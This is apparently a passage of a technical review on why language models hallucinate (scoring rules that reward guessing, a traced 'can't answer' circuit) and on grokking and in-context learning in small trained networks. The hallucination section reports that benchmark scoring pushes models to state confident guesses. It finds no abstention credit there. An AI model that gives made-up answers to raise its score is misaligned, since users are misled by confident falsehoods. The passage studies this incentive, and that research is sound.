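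Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, make the much stronger claim that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its training. One of their proofs lists all possible models and defines the "true" answers so that each model's answer differs from them on at least one question. Another uses the halting problem, which is that no algorithm can determine for every computer program whether it will ever stop. But the first proof counts any answer that differs from the defined truth as a hallucination, even "I don't know", and the second considers only models that must answer yes or no. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample, a system that never states a falsehood because it looks up a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary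 of their work for general readers, likewise says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can decline those questions rather than state a falsehood.

### Why tests reward guessing

Since post-training could teach a model to decline, the bound can't explain why released models still make things up. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

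Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing a birthday correctly. Its expected score for guessing is 0.1, and for abstaining it is 0, so a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits ignorance. If each wrong answer costs 3 points, the expected score for the guess is

0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6

and abstaining is much better. In general, with a penalty of L points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). For a penalty of 3 this is 75%.

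Tests explain false statements more loosely than cross-entropy does. Gradient descent lowers the cross-entropy directly, whereas tests mostly affect a model through its developers, who choose data, designs and training methods partly by the scores. Developers can also accept a lower score. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it answered slightly fewer questions correctly than o4-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, while o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong.

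Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to test whether models respond to a scoring rule stated in the question. In the table, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point and an abstention earns 0. The percentages are for questions asked without a stated rule.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Average score, rule not stated | Average score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
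| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models scored higher when they were given the rule, and they abstained more often as the penalty for errors rose, as the incentive would lead us to expect. When the instructions said that errors carried no penalty and asked for a best guess, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so it had been declining some questions that it could answer. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, the models still answered far too often. Every model's average score was negative, so each would have done better to decline every question.

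The experimenters also tried a simple way to reduce errors. The model answered each question twice, compared the two answers and abstained if they disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9%, but it also cut correct answers from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject it. With the rule stated, the same method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

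These results show that the scoring rule changes which method looks best and that instructions change how often a model guesses, but they don't show that the usual tests caused the guessing. Showing that would require training the same base model under two scoring rules and comparing the results.

### A circuit for familiar names

The best evidence about the mechanism comes from experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. When given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, the model wrote "pickleball", although no well-known athlete has that name. When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied with an apology and wrote that it could find no definite record of him.

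The experimenters traced which features inside the network contributed to the first word of the apology. A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to occur with some recognisable kind of input, such as words about sport. One group of features, which they labelled "can't answer", became active for almost any question in the format of a conversation with a user, and made an apology more likely. Features for unfamiliar names increased this group's activity. When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the group, and the model answered "Basketball".

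The experimenters then changed the activity of these features while the model was running. When they increased the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the "can't answer" features weakened and the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. But turning on the "unfamiliar name" features in the Jordan question did not make the model decline to answer. Most of the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, which suggests that the circuit is only part of the mechanism.

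The same circuit may explain an invented reference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. In the Karpathy case, some features for known people and known answers were weakly active and suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the experimenters suppressed those features for known people and answers strongly enough, the model declined this question too. Recognising the name seems to have been enough to stop the model from declining, although it did not have the answer.

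*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already found similar signals for films, cities, sports players and songs. These signals were directions in a base model's internal activity that separate familiar from unfamiliar examples. Researchers could use the same directions to make the version trained for conversation decline questions about familiar subjects, or invent details about unfamiliar ones. Post-training had apparently put an existing signal to a new use.

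A loss-based account can suggest why the model had a signal for familiar names. One word is nearly certain after "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", while many are possible after "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". A model has to be confident in the first case and uncertain in the second to predict both well, so the signal would help lower its loss. However, the loss does not determine how post-training should use this signal. A circuit that checked whether the network had retrieved the specific fact being asked for would treat Jordan and Batkin as the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku does, but would probably have declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

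### Where the predictions differ

For a base model, the statistical account predicts false statements wherever the training data contain too little about a fact, whether or not the person's name is familiar. The circuit suggests that a model trained for conversation should give false answers especially often to obscure questions about well-known people, because the familiar name suppresses the apology. One invented reference is weak evidence for this, but it would be easy to test with questions that vary the person's fame and the fact's rarity separately.

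The circuit provides little evidence of how often a model will be wrong overall, since the experimenters traced it on only a few questions. The theorem gives a rate, but only for base models and only if someone can count the facts that occur once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues report that a later experimental study by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relation between such facts, calibration and hallucination.

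The statistical account explains why DeepSeek-V3 might give a different birthday each time, but it cannot explain why a model answered one question and declined another of the same kind. For the two questions about papers, the experimenters found a difference in internal activity and reversed the outcome by changing it. No one could have predicted the effect of that change from the theorem, because the theorem does not refer to anything inside the network.

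Neither account can yet explain how much finished models differ from each other. The website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. All three are 2026 models that have since been superseded. The rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those where it abstained, so a model can lower it by abstaining more often. The site is a secondary source, and its figures need checking against the test itself. If they hold, a gap this large would be hard to attribute to next-word prediction or public tests, because all three developers use next-word prediction and compete on many of the same tests. The gap more likely comes from differences in post-training, such as how much each developer penalises a wrong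 answer compared with an admission of ignorance. No one can check whether those penalties predict the rates until the developers publish them.

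## Modular addition: deriving the algorithm from the training objective

Researchers who train a small network on arithmetic have access to every detail of its training. Many have studied modular addition, which is adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Hours on a clock work this way with p = 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 10 + 3 = 13 leaves a remainder of 1. The experiments below use a prime p.

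For modular addition, researchers have a detailed description of the network's mechanism and a proof that derives a very similar mechanism from a training objective. This makes the task a good case for studying how much of a network's internal design follows from the loss it was trained to minimise.

### Grokking

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition with p = 113. They used 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs for training, with cross-entropy loss and weight decay, and kept the rest for testing.

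The cross-entropy is computed only on the training sums. A network could make it almost zero by memorising about 3,800 answers and giving any answers to the other 8,900 or so. At first, this is roughly what happened. Accuracy on the training sums quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on the test sums stayed low. After around 10,000 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

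Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking". The jump is a clear case of underdetermination, because the memorising and generalising networks both fit the training data almost perfectly. A better fit can hardly explain why training moved from one to the other.

### The algorithm inside the network

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It uses angles, much as a clock does:

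1. It represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/p, and the whole number k, the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind round the circle.
2. It combines the two inputs with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc). This equals 1 if c is the right answer and is smaller otherwise.
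4. It adds up the results for several frequencies. The total is the logit of c, the score that the network converts into a probability.

With p = 7 there are only three different frequencies. For 5 + 4, the scores are:

| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
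| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Any single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but the nearest wrong answer scores almost as high. Adding frequencies widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at another.

With p = 113 there are 56 frequencies, and the network relied on five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A sum of five cosine waves accounted for 95% of the variation in its logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five from the logits, the loss rose sharply. When they removed everything else, the loss on the whole task fell by 70%, so the remainder was mostly noise. Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks.

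Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could follow its development during training. At intervals they deleted the five frequencies from the network's output and measured how much worse it did on the training sums. For the first 1,400 epochs the network did not use the frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it relied on them increasingly, although its test accuracy hardly changed. Test loss fell suddenly only after that, as the memorised answers faded. The jump in accuracy therefore came at the end of a gradual process. The total size of the weights fell while the circuit was forming and fell faster during the final stage, so the researchers concluded that weight decay was probably driving the change.

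They could not predict when the jump would come. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) proposes a law for the length of the delay under AdamW, the optimiser they used.

### Why the maximum margin matters

This description of the mechanism does not explain why training produces cosine waves, when many other networks could add equally well. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) derived the waves from the training objective for a simpler kind of network.

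Their argument depends on the margin. For a single example, the margin is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer. In the table above, it is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38 with k = 1 alone, and 3.5 with all three frequencies. The margin of a dataset is the smallest margin of any example in it. Larger weights produce larger logits, so we can compare two networks fairly only if their weights have the same overall size, called the norm. The normalised margin is the margin after rescaling the weights to a norm of 1.

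The training objective has two parts:

average cross-entropy + λ × (norm of the weights)^r

The second part is the regularisation, which penalises large weights. Ordinary weight decay is one version of it. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and r is any fixed positive power.

If a network already gets every example right, scaling up its weights raises all its margins and so lowers the cross-entropy, which approaches zero but never reaches it. There would therefore be no best network without the weight penalty, because larger weights would always lower the loss a little more. The penalty makes the best network one that achieves large margins with small weights. In the networks that Morwani and colleagues study, doubling all the weights multiplies the logits by eight, so a network with a normalised margin of 0.1 needs a norm of about 5.8 to reach a margin of 20, while one with a normalised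 margin of 0.2 needs only about 4.6.

As λ shrinks towards zero, the best weights grow and so do the margins. The cross-entropy of an example falls roughly as e^(−margin), so the examples with the smallest margin come to account for almost all of the loss. Other differences between networks, such as how many wrong answers score close to the right one, change the loss only by a limited factor, so a slightly larger normalised margin eventually outweighs them. In the limit, the networks that minimise the whole objective therefore have the largest possible normalised margin. Wei and others proved this in 2019 for networks whose outputs scale with a fixed power of their weights, if some such network gets every example right.

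### The theorem

Finding out what training favours then becomes a problem in geometry, which is to find the network with the largest margin. Morwani and colleagues solved it under these conditions:

- The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron adds a weight for a to a weight for b, squares the result, and multiplies it by an output weight for each possible answer c.
- There are at least 4(p − 1) neurons.
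- To compute the norm, one takes the ordinary length of each neuron's list of weights, cubes it, adds up the cubes and takes the cube root.
- The training data contain all p² sums.

The largest possible normalised margin is then √(2/27) / (√p × (p − 1)). In any network that reaches this margin, the weights of each active neuron form cosine waves of a single frequency, and each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies occurs in at least one neuron.

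Squaring provides the multiplication that the trigonometric identities need, since (x + y)² contains the term 2xy. It is also why each neuron has only one frequency. Averaged over all sums and all wrong answers, a neuron's contribution to the gap between right and wrong answers is proportional to a total of products, one for each frequency. Each product multiplies the frequency's strength in the weights for a, in the weights for b and in the output weights. The norm limits the total of the squares of these strengths. A neuron with only one frequency contributes, say, 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If its weights are divided equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to 0.71, each product to 0.35 and the total to 0.71, which is 29% less than with one frequency.

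The table for p = 7 shows why the whole network nevertheless needs every frequency. With this norm, dividing the neurons' total equally among n frequencies gives each wave 1/n of its full height. The margin is then 0.38 with one frequency, 0.80 with k = 1 and k = 2, and 1.17 with all three. The average gap between the right answer's score and a wrong answer's score is 1.17 in every case. The margin is the smallest gap, which equals the average only when all the wrong answers have the same score, as they do in the last column.

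To show that the result is not trivial, Morwani and colleagues also construct a network that adds correctly without any such waves. It is a lookup table with two neurons for each pair of inputs, which together produce the right answer for that pair and nothing for any other. Large enough weights bring its cross-entropy as close to zero as we like, but it needs larger weights than the wave-based network to reach the same low loss. For p = 71, if we balance the weights within each neuron, its normalised margin is about one-sixth of the maximum.

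In an experiment with p = 71 and 500 neurons, gradient descent with a small penalty approached the predicted margin. Almost every neuron ended with a single frequency, and the neurons were spread fairly evenly over all 35 frequencies. The lookup table would have needed 10,082 neurons, so training could not have found it here, whatever its margin. However, a solution with only a few frequencies would easily have fit in 500 neurons and also given the right answers. The even spread is weaker evidence than the margin, because 500 neurons with random starting weights might cover 35 frequencies by chance.

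This is an unusually good case of the claim that training finds a "simple" solution, because the objective includes the measure of simplicity, the norm, and the experimenters could compare the trained network with the best possible value.

### What the derivation leaves out

The theorem explains the form of the algorithm, but it covers training on every possible sum, so it does not explain grokking, in which a network trained on 30% of the sums learns the other 70%. It also describes the networks with the lowest possible value of the objective without showing whether gradient descent will find one or how long it will take. In the experiment, Morwani and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.05 to 51.2 over the first 10,000 steps, because the gradient becomes extremely small once the network gets every answer right.

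The theorem's prediction that a network uses every frequency fails for transformers. For p = 113 that would be 56 frequencies, but Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same split in earlier work, in which simple one-layer networks used all the distinct frequencies (about half as many as there are numbers) and transformers used far fewer. This does not refute the theorem, which assumes squared activations and an unusual norm rather than a transformer with ordinary weight decay. But the algorithm Nanda and colleagues found still has no complete derivation. Morwani and colleagues found a smaller departure from the theorem when they tested networks with ordinary weight decay and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The typical neuron had about 90%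 of its strength in one frequency.

Nanda and colleagues had also published the mechanism before anyone derived it. Morwani and colleagues already knew about the cosine waves they set out to explain, and they chose an activation and a norm for which they could prove a result. We therefore can't count the waves as a successful prediction, although the exact value of the margin was new and their experiment could have contradicted it. The method also shows how the features should change when the task changes. When the task is combining permutations instead of adding numbers, the method leads to a different set of features, which other researchers had also observed beforehand.

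Later work on modular multiplication suggests how theory might help researchers find mechanisms. Networks can learn this task too, but earlier researchers found that the weights contained all frequencies at once and seemed hard to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that those researchers looked for waves across the wrong ordering of the numbers. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. With p = 7, for instance, 3² leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7 and 3⁴ leaves remainder 4, so 2 × 4 has the same remainder as 3⁶, which is 1. When the numbers are arranged by exponent instead of by size, the weights again contain only a few frequencies, and the network turns out to be adding exponents. Neither of Morwani and colleagues' theorems about groups covers this case exactly, but their general finding that the features match the symmetry of the task would have been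 a reason to try that arrangement.

Similar features occur under other training set-ups. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, trained on modular addition with pictures in place of numbers. It also groks, and combines periodic features with trigonometric identities. Diffusion models usually learn by reducing a squared error, and the argument about margins does not apply to that loss, so the periodic features may depend more on the structure of the task than on cross-entropy. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports such features in models that add more than two numbers, though grokking became weaker as the number of inputs rose from two to five.

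### Circuit efficiency

To explain the late jump itself, Varma, Shah and colleagues compare two kinds of circuit in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), one that memorises the training examples and one that generalises. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights, which is close to having a large normalised margin. Their training objective is again cross-entropy plus a penalty on weight size. When both circuits fit the training data, gradient descent can lower this total by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

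Grokking follows if the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. The network memorises first, then gradually shifts its weights to the generalising circuit. Varma and colleagues reproduced the delay before generalisation in a small simulation with one adjustable strength for each circuit. The delay disappeared when they made both circuits equally fast to learn, and when they made the generalising circuit the less efficient of the two, the network never shifted to it.

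They then asked how efficiency should depend on the amount of data. A circuit that adds correctly already handles any new example, so its efficiency should stay the same however many examples there are. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it should need larger weights as the dataset grows. Memorising should therefore be more efficient than adding when there are very few examples, and less efficient when there are many. The two should be equally efficient at some size in between, called the critical dataset size.

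To test the premise, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on enough correct sums that they relied almost entirely on cosine waves. The memorising networks needed larger weights to produce logits of a given size when there were more examples, but the generalising networks did not.

Varma and colleagues predict that a network that has already generalised will go back to memorising if training continues on a dataset below the critical size, because the memorising circuit is then the more efficient one. They call this "ungrokking". It should happen even though the smaller dataset contains nothing new and the network already answers all of it correctly. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums and then continued training on small subsets. When the subsets were below a certain size, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero.

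The strength of weight decay should not affect where this happens. Stronger decay penalises large weights more in both circuits, but does not change which circuit needs larger weights. In the experiment, the curves of test accuracy against dataset size almost coincided for different strengths of weight decay. The same was true of most of the other arithmetic and symmetry tasks tested.

They thought that a network trained on a dataset near the critical size might end with a mixture of both circuits and so reach only moderate accuracy, which they call "semi-grokking". The theory allows this outcome, but training could also settle on one circuit. They ran 200 networks on datasets of between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. At least six showed clear semi-grokking at the end, including one that levelled off at 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalised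 fully.

Ungrokking is the strongest evidence for this account, because it is hard to see why anyone would have expected it without the account, and the predicted independence from weight decay could easily have turned out to be false. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence, because few of the runs showed it and the account would have survived without it.

The critical size is also less definite than the theory implies, and in an appendix Varma and colleagues call it "an oversimplified concept". Networks that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, but networks that started from a generalising solution fell to 70% only with 800 to 1,000. The objective is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from where training started. In their comparisons on small datasets, the networks that started from the generalising solution always ended with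 a lower training loss, so training from random weights had missed a better solution.

An earlier result of Nanda and colleagues may also conflict with the theory. With p = 53, their networks never generalised at a weight decay of 1 but did at a weight decay of 5. On Varma and colleagues' account, stronger decay can make a network generalise sooner but can't change which circuit it ends up using. Perhaps the networks with weaker decay needed more time. Nanda and colleagues normally trained for 40,000 epochs, and some of the runs on small datasets in the later study took millions. Training the p = 53 networks for longer at the weaker decay would show whether they eventually generalise.

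This account relies on both the network's mechanism and its training loss. It assumes that the network contains only two kinds of circuit, one that memorises and one that generalises, and the evidence for the generalising kind comes from Nanda and colleagues' study of the weights. The predictions come from the regularised loss. They require only that the memorising circuit needs larger weights as the data grow and the generalising circuit does not, so they would be the same if the generalising circuit used something other than cosine waves. Varma and colleagues say they do not know how the memorising circuit works.

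Neither the objective nor the finished network's weights would have been enough alone. Someone who knew only the objective could expect training to move towards smaller weights, but not to pass from one distinct circuit to another. Researchers could describe the circuit for addition by examining the finished weights, but they could not have predicted from them that training on less data would destroy it.

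### Networks that add in a different way

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that similar networks with the same objective often add in different ways, so the objective does not determine the algorithm. They call Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock and describe another, the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line closest to the midpoint. The lines cut the circle into slices, hence the name. The method fails when the inputs are directly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

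The Pizza's logit for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

while the Clock's has only the second factor. A Pizza network should therefore be less confident when a and b are nearly opposite, and this allowed Zhong and colleagues to tell the two apart. In one network with p = 59, they kept a single circle and deleted the rest. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits, and the Clock formula explained 75%. With one circle the network got only 33% of the sums right, and with three it got 91%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

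Which algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture. A transformer's attention mechanism combines information from different positions in the input and can multiply quantities that depend on that input, as the Clock requires. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU can easily provide. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from none to normal, and found that networks usually learned the Pizza when attention was weak and the Clock when it was strong. The change was fairly sharp, and it happened at a higher attention strength in wider networks.

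This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only one architecture. A loss-based explanation can take the architecture into account, and a plausible reason for the change is that multiplying is easier with attention. But that explanation came after the discovery, and no one had calculated from the objective that these transformers would use the Pizza algorithm. The training data and the answers are the same for both algorithms.

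Many of the networks used neither algorithm. Among the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy on unseen sums, only 34% represented the numbers as clear circles, and the proportion was about 10% with two layers, 12% with three and 6% with four. In some of the rest, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues set a strict standard for a circle, so some of these networks may have been close to circular. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with Nanda and colleagues' finding that all the networks they trained with weight decay that generalised used a version of the Clock. Zhong and colleagues covered a much wider range of widths and attention strengths. Unless someone works out the maximum-margin solution for these architectures, we can't tell whether training found the best solution in the other networks or got stuck before reaching it.

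The theory of circuit efficiency fits this variety better, because it requires a generalising circuit but does not specify which one. For the same reason, it does not explain why a network learns one algorithm rather than another. One could measure the efficiency of the Clock and the Pizza at different attention strengths and check whether networks learn the more efficient one.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the different circuits are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. If this is right, the objective might determine the general strategy while the architecture and the starting weights determine how a network carries it out. (The possibility of several correct descriptions of one network also raises a problem for mechanistic explanation in general.)

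### Grokking without weight decay

Both derivations depend on a penalty for large weights, yet some networks grok without one. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in modular addition unless they used weight decay or some other form of regularisation. But in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023), two-layer networks grokked without weight decay, though the change was no longer sharp. The experimenters used very small steps to rule out noise or instability in training as a hidden penalty.

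*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) concludes that weight decay is neither necessary nor sufficient for grokking. In "lazy" training, the weights hardly move while the loss falls, as in the student network whose output the experimenters multiplied by 30. On this view, a network groks when it first fits the data lazily and only later begins to change its internal features. Weight decay often helps because it shrinks all the weights, which forces the network out of the lazy phase, and strong enough weight decay removes the delay before the network generalises.

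The argument about margins partly holds without the penalty. Once a network gets every training example right, larger logits still lower the cross-entropy, so gradient descent keeps changing the weights. Mathematicians have proved that, in networks like those in Morwani and colleagues' theorem, the proportions of the weights then tend towards a solution of the margin problem, but this may be only a local solution rather than the maximum the theorem describes.

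Unlike cross-entropy, a squared error can reach zero with weights of ordinary size, and its gradient is then zero too. We therefore expect late generalisation without weight decay to be possible with cross-entropy but not with a squared error. This agrees with *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), which notes that grokking without weight decay occurs in classification but, as far as is known, not in regression, where the usual loss is a squared error.

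Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, because grokking can happen without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent also favours generalising circuits in some other way, and that this effect adds to that of weight decay. This would explain why weakening weight decay slows grokking but does not always prevent it. It would also complicate their most precise prediction. If the other effect does not rank circuits by the size of their weights, the critical dataset size should begin to shift when weight decay is very weak.

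## Learning from examples in the prompt: predicting outputs without the weights

A network that groks modular addition first memorises and then generalises, but some transformers trained for in-context learning do the opposite. They first learn a method that works on problems they have never seen, then lose it with further training and come to rely on the particular problems in their training data. In-context learning means adapting to information in the prompt without changing the weights. For example, if a prompt contains several film reviews labelled A or B, a language model can often work out what the labels mean and label the next review.

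*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula that predicts the outputs of such networks through most of their training. The formula uses the loss and complexity of two candidate methods, and nothing from inside the network.

### Three tasks and two ways to solve them

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers on collections of between 4 and 4,096 tasks. Every training sequence was new, but the tasks behind the sequences always came from the same collection. There were three settings:

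- Balls and urns. Each task is an urn with its own mix of ball types. The network sees a series of draws from one urn and predicts the next draw.
- Linear regression. Each task is a list of coefficients. The network sees inputs paired with outputs, where each output is a weighted sum of the input's components plus some noise, and predicts the output for a new input.
- Classification. Each task is an item with a label, 0 or 1. The network sees a series of labelled items, then a noisy version of one of them without its label, and predicts the label.

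The researchers defined two ideal predictors for each setting. The memorising predictor treats the training tasks as the only possible ones and averages their predictions, weighting each task by its probability given the prompt. The generalising predictor allows for any task the researchers could have drawn for training. In linear regression it is ridge regression, a standard way of estimating coefficients from noisy data. In classification it copies the labels of similar items in the prompt, whereas the memorising predictor ignores the prompt's labels and uses the ones from training.

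Suppose there are two colours of ball and only two training urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%. After the draws red, red, blue, the first urn is four times as probable as the second, so the memorising predictor gives red a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The generalising predictor adds one to the count of each colour and gives red (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 60%. Now suppose the draws come from a new urn and 60 of the first 100 are red. The memorising predictor assigns almost all its probability to the 80% urn, so it gives red 80%. The generalising predictor gives red 61/102, or 59.8%.

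The memorising predictor is the ideal minimiser, because every training sequence comes from a task in the collection. But Raventós and others found in 2023 that networks trained on enough regression tasks end up close to the generalising predictor. In the same year, Singh and others found that a network can generalise first and memorise later, which researchers call transience. Wurgaft and colleagues reproduced both effects in all three settings. Training reaches the generalising predictor first despite its higher training loss, whereas from the loss alone we would expect training to lead straight to the memorising one. This differs from modular addition, where the memorising and generalising networks fitted the training data about equally well, so a preference for small weights could decide between them.

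### Weighing loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues use rational analysis to ask how an ideal learner with a network's limitations would choose between the two predictors. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of memorising are the sum of a term for the evidence and a term for the learner's initial preference.

Each training sequence provides evidence. Because the loss is a negative log probability, a sequence moves the log odds towards memorising by ΔL on average, where ΔL is the generalising predictor's loss minus the memorising predictor's loss. An ideal learner would collect N × ΔL of evidence from N sequences, but neural networks learn more slowly. Their loss usually follows a power law, so after n steps it exceeds its final value by about A/n^α, where A and α are constants. The sum of these excesses over N steps is roughly proportional to N^(1 − α), which Wurgaft and colleagues use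 in place of N.

The initial preference is for simpler predictors. A predictor's complexity, K, is the length of the shortest computer program that implements it, and its initial probability is proportional to 2^(−K^β). No one can compute this length in general, so the estimate is the size of the smallest file that any of four compression programs produces from the code and data the predictor needs. The memorising predictor has to store every training task, so its file grows with the number of tasks.

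Together these give

log odds of memorising = γ × N^(1 − α) × ΔL − C

where γ is a constant and C, the complexity term, is ln 2 × (K^β for the memorising predictor − K^β for the generalising one). The probability of memorising is then p = 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)), and the predicted output is

p × memorising prediction + (1 − p) × generalising prediction

Suppose the loss coefficient γ × ΔL is 0.02, α is 0.5 and C is 10. The log odds are then 0.02 × √N − 10.

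| Training steps (N) | Log odds of memorising | Weight of the memorising predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −8 | 0.03% |
| 160,000 | −2 | 12% |
| 250,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 360,000 | 2 | 88% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

The crossover comes at 250,000 steps. At that point, a network in the urn example would give red a probability of 64% after red, red, blue, halfway between 60% and 68%. If the complexity term doubles to 20, the crossover moves to 1,000,000 steps. If the loss coefficient also halves, it moves to 4,000,000. Adding tasks to the collection changes both quantities in these directions. The memorising predictor has to store more, and storing it lowers the loss by less, because with thousands of urns, one of them will resemble almost any new urn. With few tasks, the crossover comes so early that the network seems to memorise from the start, while with many it comes after the experimenters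 have stopped training.

The derivation is loose at one point. To get the effective number of sequences, Wurgaft and colleagues divide the total from the power law by a predictor's average loss. Doing this separately for each predictor would make the losses cancel, and the evidence would favour neither. Instead, they use a single constant, γ, for both. The factor N^(1 − α) is therefore best treated as an assumption that needs support from the fit.

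### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on 72 maps. Each map records the network's outputs at many points during 11 training runs, which used collections of different sizes. For each map, they chose the α, β and γ that best reproduced the outputs at 80% of the combinations of training time and collection size, and kept the other 20% for checking.

The formula fitted the networks' outputs closely. For linear regression, it accounted for 97% of the variation in outputs on average (mean R² of 0.97). Its mean agreement with the networks was 0.92 in classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 for balls and urns. The formula has only three parameters, whereas an earlier method, which fitted the mixture of predictors separately at every point, would have needed more than 900 for many of the maps. All three parameters were necessary. Without β the formula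 penalised complexity far too heavily, and without α it predicted memorisation much too early.

The formula also led to new predictions. One was that a network's shift towards memorising would follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1 − α), and it did. Another was that behaviour would change quickly near the crossover, but Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the speed of change from the same fitted curves, so this is hardly a separate test.

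The riskiest prediction was that the crossover time should grow faster than in proportion to the number of tasks. To test this for balls and urns, the experimenters trained networks on up to 128 tasks for 100,000 steps, on 256 tasks for 2 million and on 512 tasks for 10 million. The crossover time did grow faster than proportionally, although the last two crossovers departed from the predicted times because the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than expected. They also had to lower the learning rate gradually during these runs. With a constant rate, networks often levelled off at a mixture of the two predictors, whereas the formula implies that they should memorise completely. In linear regression, lowering the rate worked when training began with 500 warm-up steps but largely failed with 5,000.

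### What the fit can and cannot support

The formula does not use the weights, but its three parameters come from the outputs of networks that have already been trained. Someone who knew only the loss, the data and the architecture therefore could not use it to predict when a network would start to memorise. Wurgaft and colleagues found that β falls exponentially as the network's layers become wider, and suggest that larger networks penalise complexity less. This trend describes fitted values, and using it to make a prediction would mean calculating β for a new width before training the network.

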